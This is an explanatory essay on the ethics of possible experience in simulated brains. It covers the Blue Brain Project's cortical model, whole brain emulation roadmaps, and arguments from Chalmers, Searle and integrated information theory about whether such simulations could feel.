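# Ethical questions about experience in simulated brains, from the Blue Brain Project to fly brain emulation

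## What brain simulation projects build, and why their products might matter morally

A brain simulation is a computer model that calculates the activity of all or part of a brain at a chosen level of detail. Neuroscientists use such models to test ideas about how nervous tissue works and to try experiments they could not carry out on a live animal. The best-known attempt at a simulation in close biological detail was the Blue Brain Project, which ran from 2005 to 2024 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university. It aimed to rebuild a rodent brain in software from the cells upwards, and its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, hoped to go on to a human one. The Human Brain Project (HBP), a ten-year European research programme that began in 2013, grew partly out of the same ambition.

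Researchers might have moral duties to a model of a brain that they don't have to a model of the weather, because animals feel pain with their brains, and some philosophers hold that a good enough copy of a brain would feel pain too. If they are right, a researcher who damages such a copy to study a disease, or runs it through the same injury a thousand times, is doing this to a being that can feel pain.

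Most existing simulations cover a small piece of tissue. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presents Blue Brain's main example, a simulation of a little under a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a young rat. A whole brain emulation would simulate one entire brain faithfully enough to reproduce that brain's functions and behaviour. For example, a laboratory might scan the brain of a mouse that had learned a maze, run the copy in a simulated body, and watch the simulated mouse take the right turns. Nobody has emulated a mammal's whole brain, though groups working on the fruit fly, which has a far smaller brain, have come closer.

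Experience here means phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's now standard phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to taste coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be a coffee machine, even though the machine registers the temperature of the water. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A rat with a burnt paw is sentient if the burn hurts. We can at least imagine a creature that has experience but not sentience because it sees colours and hears tones without any of them feeling good or bad.

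A being that matters morally for its own sake has moral status, and philosophers call it a moral patient. Smashing a car wrongs its owner, whereas kicking a stray dog wrongs the dog. Intelligence is not part of either definition. A newborn rat can solve very few problems, but it may still be able to suffer.

### Building a detailed simulation

The Blue Brain team began with brain slices from two-week-old rats, cut from the somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain's outer sheet that handles touch. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons with fine glass electrodes and filled the cells with a stain. The stain was clear enough in 2,052 of them for an expert to sort the cell by its shape, and for 1,009 the team could trace the branches into a three-dimensional digital model. Slicing had cut many branches short, so the team wrote software to regrow the missing ends. They also made variants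 of each cell by slightly altering its branch angles and lengths.

To place the cells, the team needed to know the density of neurons in this tissue. Published figures ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The team therefore counted again in stained blocks of cortex and found about 108,700 per cubic millimetre. They then filled a six-sided column about two millimetres tall with neurons at that density, using the measured mix of cell types in each of the six cortical layers.

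Nobody had a connectome (a map of neurons and the synapses between them) for this piece of cortex, so an algorithm inferred the connections. It searched for every place where the axon (output fibre) of one cell ran close to a dendrite (input branch) of another, and found some 638 million in an average reconstruction. It then pruned these until the number of contacts per connection, and their spacing along the axon, matched what anatomists see in real tissue, leaving about 36.7 million synapses. The resulting wiring is typical of a young rat's cortex but does not reproduce any particular rat's. Because the cells also come from many animals, the model is not a copy of an individual that once lived.

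The last stage gives the cells their electrical life. Markram and colleagues cut each digital neuron into compartments no longer than 20 micrometres, about 260 of them in an average cell, and treated the voltage inside each compartment as uniform. A neuron's membrane holds many ion channels, tiny pores that let charged particles through, and the model has 13 kinds. For each kind the computer works out a current from an equation in the style of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who devised the approach for the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

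I = ḡ · mˣ · hʸ · (V − E)

V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which the flow of that ion would stop. The difference between them drives the current. The constant ḡ is the channels' conductance when all of them are open. The variables m and h run between 0 and 1. m measures how far the channel's gates have opened, h measures how far the channel is from the shutdown that follows opening, and the exponents x and y count the gates of each sort. In the model, E for sodium is +50 millivolts. A resting neuron sits near −70, so when the sodium gates open, the difference of about 120 millivolts drives the cell's voltage up sharply. Potassium, with an E of −85, brings it down again. That rise and fall is the nerve impulse, or spike. To choose the values of ḡ, the team ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changed the channel densities and kept the better candidates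 until a model cell fired spikes of about the right height, width and timing.

A simulation then advances in steps, each a small fraction of a millisecond. At every step, the computer adds up the currents entering each compartment through ion channels, from neighbouring compartments and through active synapses. It uses the total to calculate a new voltage and adjusts the gates accordingly. When the voltage at the root of the axon spikes, the program sends a signal to the synapses at the other end after a delay calculated from the axon's length and an assumed speed of 0.3 metres per second. Each synapse passes the signal on with some probability, as in living tissue. The program does not calculate the voltage along the rest of the axon. Even a simulation this detailed replaces part of the cell with a shortcut, which raises the question of what else could be replaced without losing anything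 important.

Much of the field uses point neurons, model neurons that leave out nearly all of a real neuron's detail. A point neuron has no spatial shape, and one or a few equations usually describe it. In the simplest version, its whole state is a single voltage that rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time, and resets after crossing a threshold. The average Blue Brain circuit has 31,346 neurons of about 260 compartments each, so the computer tracks roughly eight million voltages. The same circuit built from the simplest point neurons would need about 31,000.

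Modellers can simulate larger networks if they include less detail. In 2013 researchers in Germany and Japan used one of the fastest supercomputers of the day to simulate 1.73 billion simplified neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses, about 55,000 times as many neurons as Blue Brain's circuit. One second of activity took 40 minutes to compute. Other models have an intermediate level of detail. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a review of the field, describes one by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman that covered the whole cortex with 22 basic types of neuron, simplified dendrites and fewer synapses than a real cortex. It produced several of the rhythms that appear in recordings from human brains.

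A neuron count is a poor guide to how much of a brain a simulation reproduces. In a branching cell, a signal that arrives far out on a dendrite fades before it reaches the cell body, while one that arrives close to the cell body does not. A point neuron has no branches, so it leaves out this difference. If experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, the omission may be harmless as long as the simulation gets the firing right. If experience depends on what happens inside cells, a large network of point neurons could be less like a brain than a small network of detailed cells.

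### From Blue Brain to the Human Brain Project

Markram founded Blue Brain in May 2005 in partnership with IBM. EPFL bought an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer at a reduced price because it was still a prototype and IBM wanted to see how scientific programs would run on it. The project's first target was a neocortical column, a cylinder of tissue through the depth of the cortex that some neuroscientists regard as its repeating functional unit. Consciousness depends on the brain, but nobody has shown that a single column, cut off from the rest of it, feels anything. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, a history of the science behind such models, therefore overstates the column's role when it calls it the place "where our sensations, actions, and consciousness reside". If that were literally true, the ethical question would have arisen with the project's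 first success.

The Blue Brain Project built its first column, with simplified neurons, in 2006 and an initial model of a rat column in November 2007. Researchers at the time estimated that a real rat column had about 10,000 neurons. In 2009 Markram said that a detailed, functional artificial human brain was possible within ten years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than eight million times as many as a rat column.

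He made the forecast at a conference in Oxford, and a contributor to the university's Practical Ethics blog responded with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Scientists copy the functional aspects of a patient's mind onto a computer, delete the parts that cause a mental illness, and copy the rest back. The contributor asked whether the patient would still be the same person, and whether the answer would change if the mind were copied into somebody else's empty brain. One reader answered, as a functionalist might, that any mind sufficiently similar in function to one's own shares one's identity. The discussion was entirely about the patient's survival, and nobody asked whether the copy felt anything while it was on the computer and scientists were deleting parts of it.

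The forecast failed. In 2019, when the ten years ended, Idan Segev, a computational neuroscientist on the project, said in a talk that the team had completed a model of the mouse cortex, but that it had become too computationally demanding for their supercomputers. They were looking for ways to simplify each model neuron.

The 2015 reconstruction best shows what Blue Brain did achieve. Markram and colleagues built versions from the measurements of five animals, and these averaged 31,375 neurons, 8.1 million connections and 36.7 million synapses (two connected neurons usually share several synapses). Another version, built from the pooled measurements, had 31,346 neurons and about 36.5 million synapses. The team then simulated experiments from other laboratories without adjusting the model to fit the results. To imitate the flick of a whisker, for example, they fired 60 simulated fibres from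 the thalamus, the relay through which the senses reach the cortex, and compared the response with recordings from rats. In the model, inhibitory cells responded first, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the variety of cell behaviour looked about right, though fewer cells reduced their firing than in the rats. This was a success for the method, but it provides little evidence about experience because the rats were under anaesthetic.

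The team also listed what the model leaves out: glia (the cells that support neurons), blood vessels, the chemical modulation that shifts a brain from one state to another, and plasticity, the lasting change in synapses on which learning depends. The model also lacks the neurons that form most of the synapses in that volume of cortex. The team estimated that only about 20 per cent of these synapses come from neurons inside the volume, while the other 147 million or so belong to fibres from elsewhere in the brain.

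Blue Brain closed in December 2024, but its results have continued to appear. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor to its earlier model, about 140 times larger, with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses across eight neighbouring areas of the rat's touch cortex. It has about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. The researchers replaced the missing input from the rest of the brain with random electrical noise, using ten adjustable numbers to set its strength and structure.

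Markram had meanwhile put his larger hopes into the HBP, which aimed to simulate a human brain. The European Union chose his proposal as a flagship research programme in 2013, with funding that early reports put at up to 1.3 billion dollars. Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, who worked in the project's own ethics programme, give its value as several hundred million euros in *Beyond Research Ethics* (2019). In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission attacking the project's narrow aims and its management. After a mediation the following year, the HBP changed its leadership and turned towards providing databases, computing facilities and software that any laboratory could use, later under the name EBRAINS. Simulation remained one service among several. By 2019 Stahl and colleagues were describing the HBP as a leading case of what they call neuro-ICT, research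 that combines neuroscience and computer science to collect and analyse data.

### The argument in four premises

Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2023), in *The blue brain project*, a short commentary, names the possible emergence of consciousness in the models as a central ethical concern, next to the project's carbon emissions and its use of animals, and calls the question unresolved. The commentary contains no argument for taking the possibility seriously. One can put such an argument in four premises:

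1. Some feature of brains is sufficient for experience, so that whatever has the feature has experience.
2. A simulation could have that feature.
3. A being that can feel matters morally for its own sake.
4. People who may be creating such a being have duties to it before they know whether they have created one.

If all four claims are true, the builders of a sufficiently brain-like simulation owe it some care, even if they doubt that it experiences anything.

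Premise 1 is the least contested. Dualists can reject it, since they hold that the mind is something beyond the physical, and so can anyone who thinks a brain gives rise to experience only together with a living body. The premise does not specify the feature, and most of the disagreement over premise 2 is about what it is.

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and how they interact, regardless of what the parts are made of. If this is right, a simulation that reproduced the interactions closely enough would have the feature, and premise 2 follows almost immediately. Biological naturalists deny premise 2 because they think experience, like digestion, depends on properties of living or biological matter that a computation does not reproduce. Integrated information theory (IIT) also conflicts with premise 2, for a different reason. It identifies consciousness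 with the integrated causal structure of a physical system, which here means the computer's circuits rather than the simulated neurons, and a conventional computer's circuits have the same kind of causal structure whatever the computer is simulating. An adherent of IIT could still accept experience in an artificial device with the right physical wiring, which a biological naturalist has no particular reason to do.

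The word "could" in premise 2 is also ambiguous. Somebody may agree that a perfect emulation would have experience and still think it absurd to worry about anything that exists today. People who find current simulations too crude to raise the question dispute the premise only as it applies to those simulations, and they can cite the omissions from the 2015 reconstruction as evidence. The strength of that evidence again depends on which feature is missing. A functionalist would hardly be troubled by the lack of blood vessels if the neurons behaved correctly without them, but might be troubled by the lack of four-fifths of the inputs.

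Premise 3 is nearly common sense when applied to sentience. The weak point is its link to premise 1, which covers experience in general. A simulated patch of touch cortex might have sensations that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and philosophers disagree about whether a being with only such sensations would matter morally. Someone who thinks it would not needs a further premise, that some of the simulation's experiences would feel good or bad. Those who tie moral status to rational agency can deny premise 3 outright, but they would then have to deny moral status to live rats as well as simulated ones.

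The case for precaution depends on premise 4, which has familiar parallels. For example, a demolition crew searches a building before blowing it up, even when the building is almost certainly empty. If premise 4 is accepted, the first two premises need only establish a chance of experience in a simulation that is large enough to take seriously, so thinking premise 2 is probably false isn't enough to reject the argument. Opponents of premise 4 reply that a crew can search a building and know when it has finished, whereas there is no agreed way to search a simulation for experience. They can add that if any chance at all creates a duty, there will be duties to a great many computer programs. Precaution can also cause harm, since a laboratory that gives up a simulation may go back to experiments on live rats, whose capacity for pain is in much less doubt.

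## The view that a faithful simulation of a brain could have experience

The simplest case for experience in a simulated brain starts from physics. Tyler Bancroft put it forward in 2013, and Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, an article on the ethics of emulation, quotes the central passage. Its steps are:

1. Neuroscientists generally accept that consciousness is a property or product of the brain.
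2. The brain processes information through the combined activity of its cells, both neurons and glia.
3. Brain cells are physical systems, which obey the laws of physics.
4. Equations can therefore represent them to any level of precision.
5. A computer can solve those equations.
6. So a computer can simulate a brain's activity to any level of precision, and we must consider the possibility that such a simulation is conscious.

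The first five steps of Bancroft's argument concern what a brain does, but the conclusion is about what a simulation might feel. A kidney also obeys the laws of physics, yet a computer could simulate its filtering to any precision without producing urine. A simulated pocket calculator, however, really does add. The argument works only if experience is more like adding than like making urine, as functionalism claims. Kent (2019) writes in *Replication Ethics* that even if a finite list of features and processes accounts for all human behaviour, it doesn't follow that a computer emulation of a brain is conscious, unless one takes a functionalist view of consciousness.

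Bancroft concludes only that we must consider the possibility that a simulated brain has experience, so his argument requires only that we can't rule out functionalism. This makes his conclusion hard to reject, but also not very informative. Somebody who gives functionalism one chance in a hundred and somebody nearly certain of it can both accept the argument, and they will probably disagree about how to treat a simulated rat.

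Even if functionalism is right about other mental states, it may not cover experience. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a critical assessment of whole brain emulation, points out that the view is attractive for beliefs. It would be hard to see why anyone should call a state a belief if it did not come from perception, did not combine with desires to produce behaviour and never served as a premise in reasoning. It is less obvious that seeing something as green consists in playing such a role. A defender of experience in simulations therefore needs a separate argument that function is enough for experience.

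### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument of this kind is a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses it to defend his principle of organizational invariance. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) A system's functional organization consists of its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and outside inputs. The principle is that two systems have exactly the same experiences if they are in corresponding states and share this organization in enough detail to determine how they would behave. Chalmers proposes this as a law of nature, not a definition of experience, so even some dualists can accept it.

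In one thought experiment, a man at a basketball game sees bright red uniforms, hears a noisy crowd and has a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a silicon chip. Converters turn the electrical and chemical signals arriving at the chip into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other converters turn the result back into signals for the neighbouring neurons. Those neurons receive the same signals that the original neuron would have sent, so the rest of his brain carries on as before, he goes on cheering, and his headache is presumably the same too.

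The surgeon then replaces the next neuron with a silicon chip. The two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeon can remove the converters between them. As the surgeon replaces more neurons, the man says and does at every stage what he would have done with an untouched brain, including when someone asks about his head. Eventually he has no neurons left, and Chalmers calls this final system Robot.

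Suppose that Robot feels nothing because silicon is the wrong material. Then the man's experience disappeared as chips replaced his neurons, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, he had the full noise and the full headache until one more chip, out of some 86 billion, ended both. Swapping that neuron back and forth with its chip would turn his experience on and off. The surgeon could even replace parts of the neuron, until the change came down to a few molecules. Chalmers admits that he can't disprove this, but he says that no known fundamental law contains such a jump, and that any place for it would be arbitrary.

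If the experience faded, the patient halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have a weaker version of it. Perhaps Joe sees pale pink where he used to see bright red, hears only a distant rumble, and feels the mildest twinge in his head. Yet every part of him works as it did before, so he still praises the vivid uniforms and complains about the headache. He is conscious and perfectly rational but wrong about nearly everything he feels. John Searle, a critic of machine consciousness, suggested that such a patient might know the truth and hear his own voice denying it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for that knowledge, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game. He concludes that the experience most likely never faded, and that Robot has the headache too.

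The weakest step is the claim that a rational person couldn't be as wrong as Joe. Chalmers bases it on ordinary life. Experience fades when we fall asleep, for example, but our abilities fade with it, and we don't go on believing that we are wide awake. There are people who have lost their sight through brain damage and insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Ned Block finds this reply question-begging. Joe counts as healthy only if health depends on functional organization alone, and a critic who thinks the material matters will say that Joe's ability to observe his own experience has broken down. The critic seems to me to have a point about the evidence as well. -- 

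every person whose judgements Chalmers can appeal to has had a brain made of neurons, and nobody knows whether the same reliability would carry over to a brain that is half silicon.

Mogensen himself rejects both the sudden and the gradual loss of experience. Suppose that experience is a pattern of activity in a brain. There may be no sharp point at which a mixture of neurons and chips stops being a brain. Similarly, if the bronze in a statue of Aristotle is replaced with gold bit by bit, there is no sharp point at which the statue stops being bronze. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is certainly no bronze statue of anyone else. In the same way, it could be indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, but certain that he has no duller one in its place. There would then be no stage at which Joe is definitely conscious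 but badly wrong about what he feels.

This answer runs into a problem if the surgeon begins with all the neurons that handle vision. A biological theory would then seem to imply that Joe hears the crowd but sees nothing, while believing that he can still see. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of a brain's activity give rise to experience only as parts of one overarching pattern, so that hearing can't continue by itself once vision has gone. He also has to assume that there are borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, deny. Both assumptions are controversial, but someone who already believes that experience requires neurons can reasonably hold them, so the replacement argument makes that belief harder to defend without refuting it.

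### Whether the copy would feel the same things

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot feels something. How we should treat a simulation also depends on what it feels. If a simulated rat felt a pleasant warmth whenever a real rat would feel a burn, there would be no reason to protect the simulated rat from burns.

Chalmers's second argument, about "dancing" qualia, is meant to close the gap. Suppose that Robot sees blue where the original man sees red. Between them is a series of systems in which the surgeon has replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten steps can't lead from red to blue unless at least one of them is large enough to notice, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in only a tenth of their parts. The surgeon now installs the second system's extra silicon circuit in the first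 system as a backup, with a switch between the circuit and the neurons it duplicates. When somebody flips the switch back and forth, the apple the man is looking at changes colour for him, but he notices nothing, because both circuits affect the rest of his brain in exactly the same way.

In 1995 Chalmers thought this the more powerful of the two arguments, though Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the fading qualia argument. Chalmers also suggests that if someone performed the experiment, the subject's report that nothing had changed would be hard to dispute. But an opponent who accepts the set-up predicts the same report, so the report couldn't show which of them is right.

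Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument, one of which affects brain simulation. A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain can't simply take over from living neurons. The 2013 supercomputer model, for example, ran 2,400 times slower than real time. Chalmers answers that one can imagine the test on a brain slowed down to match the circuit. Only the change of speed might then alter the experience, and he sees little reason to think it would.

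### From silicon neurons to a computer program

Robot still has a separate chip for every neuron. In a simulation on an ordinary computer, the neurons are numbers in memory that processors update at each time step. So someone could accept everything about Robot and still doubt that a program has the required organization.

Chalmers extends the argument with another series of replacements, in which tiny people rather than chips take over the work of the neurons. At first each person does the work of one neuron. Each then takes on two neurons, then four, and they keep written records of the state of every neuron. At the end a single person runs from record to record and updates them all. Chalmers says that if the marks on paper still affect one another in the pattern of the original neurons, the system as a whole has the original experiences, but the person updating the records doesn't have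 them, any more than a processor would.

This last series is much closer to what a brain simulation does, but the argument has somewhat less support here. A chip that replaces a neuron is still a physical object in the same place, acting on the same neighbours. When one worker serves every neuron, the neurons affect each other only through him. A functionalist will say that only the pattern of dependence counts, and that it is intact. Integrated information theory implies that the change does matter, because it ties experience to the physical causes inside the machine.

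The principle also applies only to a copy with the complete organization of a conscious brain. Chalmers notes that if no chip could do the work of a neuron, the principle would still be true but would not apply to silicon. Blue Brain's patch of cortex is an incomplete simulation, without the functional organization of any whole animal, so the replacement argument does not show whether it could have experience. Chalmers leaves open what sort of organization gives rise to experience, and one would have to know this to judge a partial or inaccurate copy.

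### What an emulation has to copy

Anders Sandberg, who researches emulation and its ethics, describes the aim of emulation in terms that closely fit Chalmers's principle. In a passage reproduced in his publisher's announcement, *Can software suffer?* (2014), he proposes to scan a particular brain and build a software model whose "internal causal structure" matches the original's in all essentials. On this definition, the model must match the brain's internal steps as well as its behaviour.

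Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had made the distinction precise in 2008, in their roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output. Two functions describe how it works:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f gives the brain's next state, and g gives its output. A model has its own state X and its own functions F and G. It simulates the brain, in the strict sense, if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as f once we match each state of the model with a state of the brain. For example, a program that looks up sums in a table gives the same answers as one that adds digit by digit and carries, so it simulates the second program but doesn't emulate it.

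Under this strict definition, no model could follow a real brain for long. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original behave differently. This affects Bancroft's fourth and fifth steps, because even a very precise calculation will drift away from the brain it describes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard. Brains work despite noise, so if a model's errors are smaller than that noise, its activity will be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. This seems sufficient for the question of experience, since a person who turns left when they might have turned right is no less conscious.

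Everything then depends on which details to include. The roadmap's answer relies on scale separation, which means that events on a small scale can affect a larger one only through a few summary quantities. Physicists can predict the light of a laser without following each atom. Turbulent water has no such convenient level, and they have to simulate the small eddies to predict the large ones. If the brain is like the laser, there is some level of detail below which the particulars make no difference to how the whole behaves. The roadmap considers several places where it might lie:

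- **Cortical minicolumns.** The model would follow small groups of neurons instead of single cells. Sandberg and Bostrom think this less likely to work.
- **Synapses.** A simple rule for how each synapse changes signals, and how its strength changes, would replace its detailed chemistry.
- **Chemical concentrations.** The model would keep track of the amount of each substance and ignore individual molecules.
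- **Atoms.** The model would treat the brain as a system of interacting atoms, at an enormous cost in computing.

The consensus at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap favoured simulating the brain at a level close to detailed electrophysiology, which is roughly how Blue Brain models its cells. Some evidence suggests that small details matter, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses.

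Sandberg and Bostrom also rank what a project might achieve, from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person:

| Level | Name | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a chosen scale, and how they interact |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A map that combines the scan with the parts list |
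| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
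| 6b | Mind emulation | Experience of the same kind as the original brain would have produced |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

A simulated mouse that remembered its maze would be a candidate for level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. They list experience separately, at level 6b, and call it "not obvious" how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also bring success at the later levels. A functionalist expects a simulation to reach 6b when it reaches level 5, or perhaps earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom leave the question aside and concentrate on levels 1 to 5.

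Sandberg acknowledges that much of this is untested. Chomanski quotes his list of three philosophical assumptions and several empirical ones. The philosophical ones are physicalism (everything about the mind has a physical basis), functionalism, and "non-organicism", the claim that one can copy a brain by understanding its parts and their interactions without understanding the whole. The empirical ones include computability (a computer can calculate what the brain does), scale separation, and the ability of scanners to detect the relevant details. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, also acknowledges that its standards of success depend on assumptions in the philosophy of mind.

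Sandberg suggests viewing emulation research as a programme for testing the assumptions, and it could test some of them. If the simulated mouse took the correct turns, that would be good evidence for computability and for scale separation at the level the modellers had chosen. It would be much weaker evidence for functionalism about experience, because a copy that felt nothing would take the same turns. Scale separation concerns only which details affect the brain's larger-scale activity. If functionalism is false, a detail with no effect on that activity could still matter to experience. Simulating every atom would remove the worry about missing details, but a biological naturalist would object to that simulation just as much.

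### Emulations as the clearest case

Some writers go further than Bancroft and use emulations as a reference point for judging other artificial systems. A recent online essay, *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, calls them the clearest case of digital beings that matter morally. It argues that humans are moral patients because of their mental states, and that an emulation of a human brain reproduces the computational structures that produce those states. Tormenting the emulation would therefore be wrong for the same reasons as tormenting the human. The essay also concludes that moral status can't require living cells, since an emulation has none, and that one should look for the computational features that matter in other software, including language models.

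The essay acknowledges that its example depends on functionalism and won't persuade anyone who rejects it. But this weakens the argument more than the essay admits. A biological naturalist thinks that an emulation lacks moral status because it has no living cells. Replying that emulations have moral status, and that living cells are therefore unnecessary, assumes what is in dispute. The example can show functionalists what follows from their view, and may make that view more vivid, but it gives nobody a new reason to hold it, whereas Chalmers's argument is at least meant to provide one.

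One reader of the essay objected to its use of extreme thought experiments, arguing that they are a poor way to find out which component of moral status matters, because people build moral status from many components and it has a limited range of application. Another reader thought the essay relied too heavily on good and bad feelings, and asked whether it would be permissible to kill five beings with rich experience but no such feelings to save one human. If not, even a simulation that never suffered could have moral claims.

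A more modest version of the argument avoids the circularity by claiming only that if any software has experience, a faithful emulation of a human brain does. The emulation keeps the whole functional organization of a being that certainly has experience and changes only the material. Functionalists should accept this claim, and a biological naturalist can accept it too while doubting that any software has experience. An adherent of integrated information theory has less reason to rank emulations above all other artificial systems, since under that theory hardware wired like a brain is a better candidate for experience than any program.

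## The view that a simulated brain would feel nothing

Critics of functionalism can grant that an emulated mouse would navigate its maze correctly, and that each simulated neuron would fire exactly when the real one would have, and still deny that the emulation would feel anything. They disagree about what it would lack. John Searle thought it would lack the brain's causal powers. According to integrated information theory, it would run on the wrong kind of circuit. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that it would probably have to be alive to feel anything, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum suspects that it would leave out essential chemistry. These differences matter in practice. For example, moving the emulation to another kind of computer might answer the objection from integrated information theory, but not Seth's.

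### Searle's water pipes

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand back for the ones he receives. People outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand any either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

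Researchers at Berkeley and MIT objected with what Searle calls the brain simulator reply. They imagined a program that reproduces, synapse by synapse, the firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If we deny that the machine understands the story, they argued, we must also deny that the speaker does. In Searle's answer, a man who speaks only English operates a huge set of water pipes instead of a computer, and each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up which valves to turn, and after he turns them, a Chinese answer comes out. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that the pipes do. He argues that they copy the pattern of the firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

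Searle's example concerns understanding, but he thinks it is the same mistake to confuse a simulation of pain with real pain. His point about symbols also applies to Blue Brain's model. The programmers treat its stored numbers as voltages, but nothing in the numbers themselves makes them represent voltages rather than temperatures.

The best reply is that the man is only one component. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese, and perhaps the man, the pipes and the rulebook understand it together. Chalmers makes the same argument about the worker who keeps written records of every neuron. Searle responds that the man could memorise the whole arrangement and do the firings in his imagination. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system, which is only a part of him, wouldn't either.

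This doesn't follow, because a man could house a system that understands something he doesn't. In the same way, a laptop that can't read an old console's games may be able to run an imitation of the console that can. Searle also objects that his opponents assume that the system understands, and that by their standard a stomach would have a mind, since digestion can be described as information processing too. The comparison with a stomach is weak here, because the pipes are organized like the brain of someone who understands Chinese, and a stomach isn't. His first objection is fair, but it applies to him as well. He relies on our finding it absurd that pipes could understand, though we have little idea what we are being asked to imagine. A man who turned one valve a second, day and night, would need about 14 months to turn one for each synapse in the tiny piece of rat cortex that Blue Brain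 simulated.

The thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a brain simulation without understanding what the simulated person understands, but it leaves open whether something else in the set-up understands. Searle allows that a machine could think if it had the brain's causal powers, and that Martians with a different chemistry might have them too. He compares the Martian question to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But he doesn't identify the powers, so an engineer can't tell whether a given machine has them.

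### How integrated information theory assesses a computer

Integrated information theory is much more specific. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it by starting from features that he takes to be evident in every experience, such as its unity, and asking what a physical system must be like to have them. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, describe a procedure that one could in principle apply to any system:

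1. Identify the system's physical elements, such as neurons or transistors, and the states each can be in.
2. Work out what the present state of each element, and of each combination of elements, implies about the system's previous and next states. For example, suppose that a logic gate switches on only if exactly one of its two inputs was on. If the gate is on now, two of the four possible earlier states of its inputs are ruled out.
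3. Divide the system at its weakest link and see how much these implications change. The size of the change is the system's integrated information, written Φ ("phi"). If some division changes nothing, Φ is zero, and the whole is no more than its parts.
4. Do the same for other sets of elements and other timescales. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts. This set is called a complex, and according to the theory it is what has the experience.

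The value of Φ gives the amount of experience, and the pattern of causes and effects determines what the experience is like.

The theory explains some otherwise puzzling facts about brains. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the human brain's neurons, yet patients who lose nearly all of it don't report being any less conscious. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it should have a low Φ. Researchers have also tested a prediction of the theory by sending a magnetic pulse into people's brains and recording the response from the scalp. In conscious people the response was widespread and varied, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stayed local or became the same everywhere. This is good evidence that integration has something to do with consciousness, but it doesn't count against functionalism, because an anaesthetised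 brain differs from a waking one in what its parts do as well as in its Φ.

Tononi and Koch consider a computer that simulates the human brain down to its synapses and axons, with Markram's project as their example. They say that the simulated neurons have no causal power of their own, just as a simulated giant star doesn't bend the space around the computer. In their view, one should apply the procedure to the transistors, which do have causal power. A neuron in Blue Brain's model receives more than a thousand synapses on average from others in the model, but a logic gate has only a few inputs. Tononi and Koch therefore suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny complexes, each with a very low Φ. It would experience "next to nothing", and the little it did experience would have no connection with the brain it was simulating, whether the simulation was of a burn or a caress.

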